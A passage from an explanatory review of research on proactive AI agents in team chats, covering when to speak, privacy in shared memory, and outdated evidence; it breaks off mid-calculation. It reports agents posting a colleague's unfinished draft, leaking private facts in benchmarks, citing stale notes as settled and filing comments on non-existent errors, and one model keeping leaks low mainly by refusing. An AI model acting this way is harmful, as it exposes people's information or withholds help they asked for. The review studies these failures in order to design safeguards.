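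In one study, 24 participants chatted on Slack in groups of three, then went through each conversation message by message, explaining what they had thought of saying and why they had said it or held back. They mentioned relevance most often, but they also stayed quiet to give others room or because they expected someone else to make the same point.

The resulting framework, Inner Thoughts, has five stages:

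1. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, triggers the process.
2. The software retrieves memories that resemble the latest message, favouring those it used recently.
3. A language model writes several candidate thoughts of under 15 words each. Some are quick reactions and others draw on the memories.
4. The model gives reasons for and against voicing each thought, then rates it from 1 to 5. It considers eight factors from the interviews, including relevance, urgency, originality and whether others have had a chance to speak. The researchers found that asking for reasons against a thought made the model less likely to overrate it.
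5. If anyone may speak next, the agent posts its highest-rated thought, provided the score reaches a threshold. If the last message was addressed to someone else, the score has to reach a separate threshold for interrupting. When no thought is good enough for an open turn, the agent stays silent or, with a probability that users can set, posts a quick reaction.

Liu and colleagues call the score the agent's motivation to speak. It resembles the score that Koala gave its drafts, but depends more on the other people in the conversation. The agent can also save a thought for later. In one simulated chat, it held back a remark about a morning run until the others began discussing the weather.

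The formula makes an agent more likely to speak the longer it has been silent, which would suit many teams badly. The software multiplies the score by 1.02 for every step since the agent last spoke, on the assumption that people who have been silent for longer are keener to join in. In the quietest version the researchers tried, the threshold was 4.09, so a thought that scored 3.6 would fall short. After seven steps of silence, the same thought would score 4.14 and the agent would post it, even though the thought was no more useful than before. That may be polite among friends, but in a work channel where members expect an agent to speak rarely, long silences are normal and should not make the agent more talkative.

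For the main test, Liu and colleagues simulated 100 casual conversations, each among four AI participants. In half, the participants used Inner Thoughts. In the other half, a model predicted the next speaker, who then replied from a fixed persona. Ten people watched five pairs of conversations each and preferred Inner Thoughts 82 per cent of the time. They also rated its turn-taking as more appropriate.

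The two methods differed in what the participants said as well as when they spoke, so we can't attribute the preference to timing alone. No one in these conversations was trying to work, either. The researchers then had six pairs of people chat on Slack with three versions of the agent: one that talked constantly, one that contributed actively and one that spoke selectively. People viewed the agents positively overall, but these were ten-minute chats about hobbies, travel and weekends, in which an extra message does little harm.

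### Letting people correct themselves first

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for Marta's situation because it deals with factual mistakes. It describes an agent that joins video meetings and listens to people discuss a document it has read. When they get something wrong or can't find an answer, the agent gives them a chance to sort it out themselves and speaks up if they don't. The researchers based this wait on studies of conversation, which have found that people prefer speakers to correct their own mistakes.

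After each turn in the conversation, Jarvis uses a language model to check whether the group has misstated a fact, needs a fact from the document, or has credited the document with something it doesn't say. A second check looks for signs that someone has resolved an earlier problem, and ordinary code then confirms that the right answer appears in the last three turns. Jarvis keeps a list of open problems and counts how often each one comes up. By default, it prepares a correction only when it has detected the same problem twice and nobody has resolved it. It discards any correction that it can't tie to a sentence in the document.

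Jarvis then waits for a chance to speak. In one mode, it starts after two seconds of silence and stops if someone talks over it for half a second. In the other, it raises a virtual hand and speaks only if someone invites it to. If nobody does within a minute, it drops the correction.

#### Results in simulated and live meetings

Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis's decisions to speak on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers, in which they planted 4,320 events. Jarvis responded to 90.6 per cent of unanswered questions and 76.9 per cent of uncorrected errors. When the participants resolved a problem themselves, it stayed silent about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then replayed the conversations in which speakers corrected their own errors, this time without the wait or the check for corrections, and Jarvis spoke before the correction 80 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence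 that waiting and checking works when people correct themselves promptly. In these scripts they always did so two turns after the error, which suits an agent that waits for a second detection.

In live meetings, people corrected far fewer problems. Twenty-three participants discussed papers with Jarvis in 14 sessions, each led by a member of the research team who made deliberate mistakes. Jarvis could have responded to 223 errors and unanswered questions. It acted on 155, participants resolved 19 first, and 49 went unresolved. Of the 164 interventions Jarvis prepared, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right and one was wrong. Waiting for people to resolve problems themselves spared them relatively few interruptions, perhaps because they didn't know the papers well enough to notice the mistakes. A team discussing its own work might notice more.

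Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. The raised hand gave the group a say over each interruption, but in ten cases someone stated the right fact while Jarvis was waiting, which made its correction redundant. Participants could also see its pending answer on screen and sometimes read it out first, which is perhaps better than having the agent speak. One participant still found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. Everyone tried the raised hand after the direct mode, so familiarity may have influenced their ratings.

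The researchers also varied how many detections Jarvis needed, from one to three, and found no clear preference. They set the defaults themselves and say the right values may differ between groups. An agent in a team chat would need to wait much longer than one in a meeting, since a colleague at lunch may take an hour to notice a mistake.

In Marta's team, an agent would need to know where people correct mistakes, because waiting longer would not be enough. An agent that reads only the channel would miss a colleague's private message to Marta, assume the problem was still open and reply in public.

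The three approaches also differ in how they wait and in what a team can change:

| Approach | What makes the agent speak | How it waits | What a team can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The model judges that an occasion for speaking applies | It says nothing and reconsiders at the next message | The rules, in plain language |
| Inner Thoughts | A thought's score reaches the threshold | It keeps thoughts it has not yet used | The thresholds for speaking and interrupting |
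| Jarvis | A problem recurs and nobody resolves it | It counts detections, then waits for a pause or an invitation | The number of detections, and whether it raises a hand |

### How well models choose the moment

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PITCH, a benchmark from several of the researchers who built PaperPing. They asked members of a conversation when a particular message would have been welcome, which none of the tests above did. PITCH gives a model the message and tests where the model puts it, whereas LoSoNA sets the moment and tests what the model writes.

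They recruited 89 people, mostly from universities, and put them in groups of two to four by shared interest. Each group chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either about a research topic or to plan something like a trip. Members then wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a train ticket or a relevant study. For each message, members of the group marked three things on the transcript, or said that the message should not appear at all:

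- the ideal turn, which is the best point at which to insert the message
- the start of the acceptable window, when the message first becomes relevant
- the end of the window, after which it is no longer useful

Members could then see one another's choices and revise their own. The result is 1,091 judgments of 384 messages from 35 conversations.

People agreed much more about windows than about ideal turns. Members chose the same ideal turn for only 30 per cent of messages, but for 77 per cent at least one turn fell inside everyone's window. Wang and colleagues measure how well a placement suits a group by its endorsement share, the proportion of members whose windows include it. If three members give windows of turns 10 to 16, 12 to 20 and 14 to 18, a message after turn 13 has an endorsement share of two thirds, while one after turn 15 satisfies everyone. They also calculate a stricter share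 that counts only members whose ideal turn matches the placement. On average, a participant's own placement fell inside the windows of 76.1 per cent of the other members and matched the ideal turns of 40.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live test, the model saw one turn at a time and had to decide whether to insert the message there. Once it chose to insert the message, it could not change its decision. In an easier version, it could see five turns ahead, and in the easiest, it read the whole transcript before choosing. Lay people recruited online also took the live test.

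| Who chose, and what they saw | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell in someone's window |
|---|---|---|
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models had the full transcript, their placements satisfied about as many members as the participants' own did. In the live test, the models' average endorsement share for windows was only 34.5 per cent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the participants chose their ideal turns with hindsight, and nobody in a live conversation can know that a better opening will come twenty turns later.

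The lay people's results support that explanation. They did 4.7 points better than the average model, a small gap for a sample of this size. The paper gives the sample as 192 placements in one place and 331 in another. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched someone's ideal turn 32.8 per cent of the time, well above the lay people. It was the best of 28, so luck may have raised its score a little. The worst configuration matched only 6.2 per cent of the time, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

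#### Why models speak too early

When the models mistimed messages live, they were nearly always too early. They placed 46.4 per cent of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0 per cent after every window had closed. Lay people were early 39.7 per cent of the time. On average, participants placed messages about halfway through the conversation, and models just over a quarter of the way through.

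Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons models gave for deciding to speak. In 92.8 per cent of cases, the reason was that the message was relevant to the current point in the conversation, and in 7.0 per cent it was that the moment was right. Models explicitly weighed waiting in only 0.14 per cent. In terms of the earlier calculation, they compared speaking now with not speaking and left out the option of waiting.

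The task makes speaking too early more likely because a single mistaken yes is final. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken yes at each turn, and the window opens after 20 turns. The chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To keep that below 10 per cent, the model could be wrong at only about one turn in 200. Any agent that reconsiders after every message has the same problem, so a model that seems accurate on single messages may still interrupt often in a busy channel.

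The prompt may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues told the models that they had information that could help the group and asked whether to insert it now, without mentioning that a later moment might be better. The researchers leave other prompts to future work. A builder could easily try adding a question about what the agent would gain by waiting. It may not help much, though, since the five-turn preview raised the share of ideal turns by only 3.4 points, perhaps because the models were early by about 11 turns on average.

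PITCH tests when to speak much more than whether to speak. Participants wrote the messages to be useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were against showing a message at all. Most of what a workplace agent could say is less welcome than these messages. PITCH also tested one message at a time, so the results don't show how members would feel about repeated interruptions.

The researchers assembled the groups in PITCH for a single 90-minute session, so the groups had little or no shared history for a model to learn from, and the models saw only the current conversation. PITCH therefore measures a general sense of timing. It can't show whether an agent would learn local norms, such as that one team likes facts during a debate while another prefers to finish arguing first.

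### Reading what people are doing

Team Agent's successes and failures suggest that an agent's timing depends on recognising what the group is doing. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues described a channel of 1,500 people in which two were monopolising the conversation. The agent suggested that they continue in a side thread, and the participant thought it had "acted very nicely". With the invented numbers above, a message in a channel that size would have to help at least 137 people to be worth posting. The agent's suggestion could meet that standard because it spared everyone else the rest of the exchange. The study does not report what the two people thought of it.

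Another participant was glad when the agent suggested that a long back-and-forth should become a meeting. But the colleagues who were only adding points of view found much the same suggestion disruptive. In both conversations, a few people sent many messages in a short time. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent could detect such surface features but not what people meant by their messages. It made a similar mistake during brainstorming by turning loose ideas into formal documents that one participant said nobody ever opened.

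Sarcasm caused a different problem. In one of its private messages about tone, the agent objected to a joke that it had taken seriously. No moment would have been right for that message, so waiting for a pause would not have helped, and neither did sending it privately. An agent that misreads the activity misjudges the value of speaking, and even a well-chosen threshold won't correct that error.

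A team can reduce these errors by writing rules that describe what the group is doing. An agent told to "suggest a meeting after twenty messages" would interrupt a productive debate. "Suggest a meeting if two people have repeated the same points and neither has added anything new" is harder for a model to apply, but it describes when a meeting would help. The team can test this rule on old conversations, both productive and repetitive.

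When the agent can't tell which kind of debate it is seeing, it should prefer a message that people can ignore. One participant pointed out that proposing a meeting creates a "social obligation", since someone has to turn down a colleague over a meeting that neither of them wanted. A suggestion to move to a thread creates much less of an obligation, and people can ignore it if the debate is going well.

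## Deciding what may be shared with whom

A well-timed message can still reveal something a colleague was not ready to show. One participant in the Team Agent study kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When someone asked in the chat how the poster was going, the participant replied that it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to it. The participant remembered thinking, "No, no, no. It's not ready."

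The agent could open the folder, and presumably everyone in the chat already could too, but the link put a draft in front of the whole team before its author wanted that. Qadri and colleagues conclude that technical access to information does not give social permission to share it. People often put files in a shared folder for convenience and count on colleagues not to go looking. An agent that searches the folder whenever a topic comes up removes that protection.

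### Five features of an information flow

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that separates access from permission. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed it to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which other theories struggled to do. If anyone on the street can see you, it is hard to say how a camera violates your privacy. The poster raises the same problem, since anyone on the team could have opened it.

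Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting, not on secrecy. For example, patients appropriately tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five features that together describe a flow, and argues that omitting any of them makes the description ambiguous. The table applies these features to the poster and to an access-control list, which records who may open or change a file.

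| Feature | In the poster case | What an access-control list records |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Team Agent, not the author | That the agent may open the file |
| Recipient | Colleagues in the chat | That they may open it too |
| Subject | The author, whose work it is | At most, who owns the file |
| Type of information | An unfinished poster | A file name and location |
| Terms of sharing | The author will show it when it is ready | Nothing |

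Nissenbaum calls the terms on which information is shared the "transmission principle". Common terms are that the subject consents, the recipient keeps the information confidential, or the law requires disclosure. Reciprocity was one of the terms the street camera changed, because people can no longer see who is watching them.

The poster case also depends on the terms. If the author had written "it's in the folder, have a look", it would have been helpful for the agent to send the same link to the same colleagues. But the author's reply implied that they would show it themselves later. The agent could have learned this from the reply, but not from any access setting.

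The theory is about personal information, so it applies only loosely to a poster, which is mainly a piece of work. It still explains what went wrong more precisely than calling the poster "private" would, because the author was looking forward to showing it to the same people.

### One memory, three channels

The problem grows when an agent carries what it learned in one channel into another. Suppose a team has a leads-only chat with four members. The leads are also in the team channel, which has 20 members, and the whole team is in a company forum with 1,500 members. In their chat, the leads are discussing whether to move a product launch from March to June. In the team channel, Priya writes that she is about to pay the deposit on a venue for the March launch.

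Some participants in the Team Agent study worked in channels like these that shared one agent and one memory. One did not want what the agent learned in a 20-person space to reach a 1,500-person space. Another used a leads-only chat for sensitive topics and wanted the agent to follow everything there but show "discretion" elsewhere. These were worries and wishes, and the study reports no actual leak between such channels. But people distrusted the agent enough to move conversations about hiring to places it couldn't see.

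Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a simple rule for shared memory. The software stores each memory with a list of the people who were present when it recorded it. It may use the memory in a new message only if everyone who will see that message is on the list. In symbols, a memory *m* is allowed when

V ⊆ Aud(m)

where V is the set of people who will see the message and Aud(m) is the memory's original audience. For the three channels, this gives:

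| Where the agent learned something | May use it in the leads-only chat | May use it in the team channel | May use it in the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads-only chat (4 people) | Yes | No | No |
| Team channel (20 people) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forum (1,500 people) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software applies the rule before the model writes anything, so the possible delay is not in the model's context when it writes in the team channel. A model that had seen the possible delay could reveal it indirectly. For example, if the agent told Priya to hold off on the deposit, she would guess that the launch was in doubt. Keeping the fact out of the context also limits what someone could deliberately extract from the agent.

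In a test of 79 synthetic scenarios, the rule kept every forbidden fact out of the context. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design, so the test mainly checks that the software applies the rule correctly.

The rule also blocks harmless material. If Ana and Ben each tell the agent the same thing in private, the agent can't mention it in a conversation with both of them. Liu accepts this, because an agent that tried to work out what people already know would sometimes guess wrong. Newcomers cause a bigger problem. Someone who joined the team channel yesterday wasn't present for any earlier conversation, so the rule, read literally, would stop the agent from using the team's memory in the team's own channel. A builder could avoid this by counting everyone who can read a channel's history as part of its audience.

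Even then, the rule checks only the recipients. Everyone in the chat could presumably already open the poster, so the rule would have allowed the link.

### What each safeguard costs

A simpler safeguard is to give each channel its own memory. Team Agent's developers did this for private conversations, keeping them out of the agent's context in group chats. The separation holds even if the model judges a situation badly, but one participant complained that it made the agent less useful. The participant compared the agent with a good program manager, who acts in the group on things people have said in private and don't want in the group chat.

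Suppose Marta tells the agent privately that she has a hospital appointment on Friday. A program manager who knew this would suggest Thursday for the team meeting without giving a reason. An agent that can't use the private conversation may suggest Friday, and Marta then has to object in front of everyone. Liu's rule would have the same effect here, although it is less restrictive because it lets the agent use what it learned in the group when it talks to Marta alone.

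With a shared memory and a disclosure check before each message, the agent could suggest Thursday. The check adds work to every message and relies on the model's judgment about what to share, which people are often unsure about themselves. One participant in the Team Agent study said that "sometimes even the engineers could not make a good distinction" between information for the team and information to share widely. If colleagues disagree about this, a builder has no agreed answers to test the check against.

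Members can also mark material themselves, as Team Agent's users could with the #NoAgent tag. This lets the people who know the terms decide, but they have to remember to tag each item. The poster's author had little reason to add a tag unless they foresaw that the agent might post a link. The tag also stops the agent from reading the item, so it can't help the author with it. A label such as "draft, ask me before sharing" would supply the missing terms and still let the agent answer the author's own questions, though it would work only if the agent obeyed it.

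A team can combine these safeguards. Separate memory makes sense for the few channels where a leak would do lasting damage, such as those about hiring or pay. Elsewhere, an audience rule can remove what readers should not see, and labels and a disclosure check can help the agent follow the terms on which information may be shared.

### How often agents disclose too much

Several recent benchmarks test whether models can make these judgments. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use a private fact without revealing it, as Marta's appointment requires. It contains 562 generated group chats among coworkers in teams of 20. In each chat, a model speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's earlier conversations, which include both a sensitive fact and its practical consequences. A colleague then asks a work question. If the employee has a chronic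 illness, for example, a good answer might turn down extra work without mentioning the illness.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, counted an answer as a leak if it stated or clearly implied the private fact, and as useful if it took account of at least one of the employee's needs or preferences. With no privacy instructions, the two strongest models leaked in 39 and 49 per cent of chats, and five smaller open-weight models leaked in 58 to 69 per cent.

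In a separate comparison, the researchers told the seven models who should not learn the fact. Six of them leaked it more often in a group chat than when the same answer would go to one person. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 26.7 per cent of group chats and 14.2 per cent of one-person cases.

The researchers also tried adding privacy instructions. The table gives the results for the two strongest models, in per cent.

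| Instructions | GPT-5.5: leaks | GPT-5.5: useful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 82.0 | 39.1 | 74.9 |
| Mild privacy prompt | 26.5 | 79.9 | 27.0 | 73.8 |
| Strict privacy prompt | 9.3 | 65.8 | 9.2 | 65.8 |
| Step-by-step privacy check | 12.9 | 71.9 | 17.9 | 73.7 |

Some safeguards reduce leaks with little loss of usefulness. The mild prompt nearly halved GPT-5.5's leaks and lowered its share of useful answers by only two points. The step-by-step check more than halved Gemini's leaks and lowered its share of useful answers by about one point. Getting the leak rate below 10 per cent reduced useful answers more, by 16 points for GPT-5.5 and nine for Gemini. The smaller models still leaked in more than half of chats under the strict prompt.

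To find out why models leaked, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them separate questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part and whether the group should learn the fact. The small Llama models often lost track of who was there. In most of their leaks, the strongest models had either misjudged what suited the group or answered every question correctly and leaked anyway. A model may therefore spot a leak in a finished draft that it did not avoid while writing, which is a reason to check the draft in a separate step. The researchers did not test such a step, because they put even their step-by-step check in the model's original instructions.

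The leak rates may be somewhat higher than a real team would see, because the benchmark counts every disclosure as a leak, including any the employee would not have minded.

#### Newer models and less obvious secrets

The problem persists in newer models. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, on 936 tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Slack, Gmail and Google Docs. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and it included details from a background check that the manager did not need to see.

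Leak rates ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers worded the tasks to invite leaks and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents and between kinds of information are more useful. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks in OpenClaw, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of credit card details, 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences.

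So agents protect information that looks secret much better than information that is sensitive only in context, such as an unfinished poster. Another benchmark, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), broke down the leaks of one model, Grok-3, by type of information and found that the model was prone to sending internal drafts to people outside the company.

An agent can also look safe on that benchmark by saying too little. Of nine models, DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the fewest cases, 15.8 per cent, but passed on only 53 per cent of the information its recipients needed. GPT-4.1 leaked in 25.9 per cent of cases and passed on 95 per cent. An agent can partly avoid this trade-off. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents and found that Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent of scenarios and refused only 1.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 kept its leaks low mainly by refusing.

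Giving agents access rules is not enough either. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory many people share, in settings such as offices and hospitals. It tells the agents the access rules and who is asking, but no method it tested was at once useful, good at following the rules and reliable at forgetting what people had asked it to delete.

In all these tests, someone has asked the agent for something, so withholding too much lets that person down. Nobody is waiting for an unsolicited message, so strict settings are easier to justify there. A proactive agent also has many chances to leak information. When Guo, Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share of tasks on which it leaked at least once rose from 32.5 per cent with one run per task to 46.0 per cent with five.

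### A check before an unsolicited message

When an agent answers a question in a channel, the channel determines who will read the answer. An agent that speaks unprompted can choose its readers, and should do so before it gathers material, because what it may use depends on who will read it. Before it sends a message that draws on stored material, its software could run this check:

1. List everyone who will see the message.
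2. For each stored fact, look up where it came from and who could see it there. Remove the fact if any reader could not.
3. Look for the terms on which someone shared it, such as "between us", "draft" or "I'll announce it on Monday". If someone has kept the telling for themselves, leave it to them.
4. Read the draft as someone who doesn't know the removed facts. If they could work one out from the wording, or from the agent's decision to speak at all, don't send it.
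5. If the message fails, consider writing privately to someone who already knows the fact and can decide whether to share it. Otherwise, stay silent.

Suppose the agent considers warning Priya about the venue in the team channel. All 20 members would see the message, and the agent learned about the possible delay from the leads-only chat, so step 2 rules out mentioning the delay. A vaguer warning to hold off on the deposit fails at step 4 because Priya would ask why. The agent should therefore post nothing in the channel.

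It then repeats the check for one reader, the lead who first suggested the delay. The lead belongs to both channels, so the agent may use both facts. If the lead has agreed to private messages, the agent can write, "Priya is about to pay the deposit on the March venue. Do you want to speak to her first?" The lead can then decide what to tell Priya.

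## When the evidence is out of date or one-sided

The agent's message about the venue helps only if the launch date is still undecided. If the leads chose a date in a meeting yesterday and the agent has only the older discussion, it will bother one of them about a settled question. An agent can misjudge a custom in the same way, because old messages stay in the log after a team changes its habits. The log is also often one-sided, because a few people write most of it. Both problems arise even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

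### Old files and old interests

Qadri and colleagues found that Team Agent treated every file in a team's shared folder as equally current and reliable. It cited old or speculative notes in live discussions, "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook revisions for contradictions, and in one team it left many comments on documents because they differed from other versions. The next day, developers found notifications about all of them, and many lost time that morning on errors that did not exist.

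Nobody opened the documents that Team Agent made from casual brainstorming, so they did little immediate harm. But an agent that treats every file as equally reliable could later retrieve its own write-up of a loose idea and cite it as the team's plan, though the study reports no such case. A builder can guard against this by requiring a team member to confirm a document the agent wrote before the agent uses it as evidence of a decision.

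Dates would have helped Team Agent with the old notes. To handle revisions and brainstorming, it also needed each document's status, such as "replaced by version 3" or "idea, not agreed".

PaperPing was slow to adapt when members' interests changed. It drew on all the papers a channel had shared, which gave it more evidence but meant that old topics continued to influence it. One participant told Wang and colleagues that it was "hard to branch out into super new papers". Members could not edit what PaperPing had recorded about them, so some created a new channel to show it their new interests. This reset its record, but also discarded all the information from the old channel that was still accurate.

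### Giving recent evidence more weight

A common remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose a team used to post status updates in its main channel but now posts them in a thread, and the agent has 90 precedents for the channel, all 120 days old, and 10 for the thread, all 10 days old. If the agent weights every precedent equally, the thread has 10 per cent of the evidence, and the agent will post in the main channel by mistake.

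Now suppose each precedent loses half its weight every 30 days, which is called a half-life of 30 days. The weights are:

Channel: 90 × 0.5^(120/30) = 5.6

Thread: 10 × 0.5^(10/30) = 7.9

The thread now has about 59 per cent of the evidence, so the agent will follow the new practice.

This result depends on the half-life. At 60 days, the thread would have only 28 per cent, and any half-life longer than about 35 days leaves the old practice ahead. The right half-life depends on how quickly the team changes its habits, which the builder usually doesn't know in advance.

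A short half-life also makes the agent forget customs that apply only occasionally. Suppose that on the last working day of each year, everyone on the team posts a holiday photo and nobody mentions work. After a year, last December's 20 photos together count for less than 1/200 as much as one message posted today. With almost no evidence of the custom, the agent might post a reminder about overdue tasks among the photos.

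Even a weekly event leaves little evidence. If the agent sees one precedent a week and each precedent loses half its weight every 30 days, the total weight never exceeds that of about seven fresh precedents, however many years the agent watches.

The agent could measure the age of evidence in occasions instead of days, so that last December's photos are only one occasion old. But the agent would then take years to notice that the team had dropped the ritual.

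### Noticing a change, setting a date or asking

Change detection means looking for a point when people began to behave differently. In the example, people posted 90 updates in the channel and then ten in a row in the thread. If they had previously departed from the custom 5 per cent of the time, even three departures in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 sets of three. If they had departed from it 30 per cent of the time, the chance would be 2.7 per cent, and an agent checking 40 such customs would expect about one false alarm. These figures assume that people act independently.

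With change detection, the agent keeps the holiday ritual, because nothing in the log contradicts it. But the agent has to see several examples of a new practice before it reacts, and it may not see enough of them if the situation is rare.

An expiry date suits an arrangement that members know is temporary, such as "no meetings on Fridays until the release". A guessed date can do harm. If the note about private corrections in Marta's team expired after six months, the agent might go back to correcting people in the channel. When a note about a lasting custom expires, the agent should therefore check whether the custom still holds rather than delete the note.

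| Method | Works best for | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by age | Frequent habits that change gradually | Forgetting customs for rare occasions |
| Change detection | Sudden changes in frequent habits | Treating a coincidence as a change |
| Expiry dates | Arrangements with a known end | Dropping a custom that still holds |
| Asking for confirmation | Rare customs, or those where a mistake does harm | Asking too often, or relying on one person's answer |

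Asking takes members' time, so it makes sense to use change detection and expiry dates to decide what to ask about. In this team, the single question "Where should I post status updates?" would settle the matter without suggesting an answer.

### Whether models use the newer version

All this determines what the agent's software gives the model. The model may still follow the old version if it sees both.

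*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search on real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Ranking statements by similarity to the question put an outdated one first 53 per cent of the time, because the old and new statements name the same cyclist and match the question about equally well. Giving newer statements more weight raised the share of searches that put the current fact first from 46 to 78 per cent. Taking the two best matches and putting the newer one first raised it to 92.5 per cent.

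But the models read the top five results, which usually still included old versions. The table shows how often two models then gave the current answer, in per cent.

| How the software handled old versions | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched by similarity alone | 55.8 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 95.7 |
| Put the newer match first | 32.9 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 94.4 |
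| Replaced old versions in the store | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.0 |

Without dates, putting the newer match first made Qwen2.5 much less accurate. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, the method helped Qwen2.5 instead, so the order caused the harm. Showing the year beside each statement nearly removed the problem for both models. This takes almost no work, so it is worth trying first.

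Replacing old versions worked even without dates, but the software has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. One method treated statements as the same fact if their wording was similar enough. With this method, the current fact came first 86 per cent of the time when every statement used full names, but only 51 per cent when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Customs are probably even harder to match, since they have no names. For example, "Tell the author first" and "don't post corrections in the channel" describe the same custom but have almost no words in common.

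A wrong replacement also destroys evidence. Marking the old version as replaced, instead of deleting it, keeps the evidence, but the search then has to use the marks. In Murshed's test, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current fact first only 35 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent when Murshed made the search prefer unmarked facts.

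#### When dates are not enough

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 74 questions. For each question, they gave the model four numbered statements, one of which was the current fact, and told it that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one of those three with the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3 14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

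The test was harder than Murshed's in one respect, because its "new" facts were invented while many of the old ones were true. For example, the models had to accept that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, when they had probably learned in training that Beaumarchais did. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. A similar problem could arise when a team replaces a custom that matches ordinary manners, such as thanking people in the channel, with one that doesn't.

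Dates can also mislead. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. The three larger models ignored the note in its original form. When the researchers made it look current in several ways, the largest model followed it every time. The date mattered most for the two largest models, and making the note one day newer than the calendar entry was enough. An old handbook may similarly get a new date when someone copies it into a new folder. The agent should therefore record when members last stated or followed a custom, not when someone last saved the file.

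Hu and Ramachandran got nearly perfect accuracy from all four models by resolving the conflict before the input reached the model. Hu and colleagues also found in their simulated group chats that models needed explicit information about versions as well as dates. Most of the models in these tests are much smaller than those in commercial agents, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

#### Changes that nobody announces

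Larger models have trouble when nobody says that anything has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the model should stop assuming that they cycle. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall.

Chao and colleagues tested each scenario in three ways. For indirect changes like the broken leg, Gemini recognised the change 69 per cent of the time when asked directly. When the question assumed the old situation, it objected only 14 per cent of the time. When a request mentioned neither the old situation nor the change, it took the change into account 55 per cent of the time.

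The last of these is closest to what a proactive agent has to do. Suppose a team jokes about a client in its channel, and then the client joins. Nobody says the jokes have to stop, so an agent that learned how to behave from last month's messages may still joke about the client.

The researchers also built a memory system that checks, as each new message arrives, which older memories it affects directly or indirectly, and marks those that no longer hold. With this system, GPT-4o mini's overall score rose from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. When nothing in the request pointed to the change, the model still scored only 43 per cent on indirect changes and 32 per cent on simpler ones. Newer models may do better, but a team should not rely on an agent to work out that a custom has lapsed. If a custom lapses because a client has joined the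 channel, for example, the person who added the client can tell the agent.

### Active members leave most of the evidence

Recent evidence can still be one-sided if it comes mostly from a group's active members. One participant in the PaperPing study said that PaperPing sometimes "overfits" to certain members. Another felt uncomfortable sharing papers outside the channel's main focus, which reflected only the active members' interests. When PaperPing recommends what active members like, others may keep their different interests to themselves, which makes the evidence still more one-sided.

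PaperPing had too little to learn from in quiet channels. One participant said the group had more interests than anyone had mentioned in the channel. Some members may not have known that their reactions affected later recommendations, so telling them might have produced more evidence with little effort.

The reactions PaperPing collected were hard to interpret because a thumbs-up did not mean approval in every channel. People can also react to a post because someone senior did. One lab channel engaged more with PaperPing's posts after the members' advisor reacted to one. If five students add a thumbs-up after their advisor does, the six reactions may reflect only one independent opinion.

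#### Counting messages and counting members

Suppose the 12 members of a group have written 200 replies to jokes. Three members wrote 140 of them, and 90 per cent of their replies welcome the joke. The other nine wrote 60, and each of them welcomed jokes in 20 per cent of their replies. These numbers are invented too. Counting messages gives:
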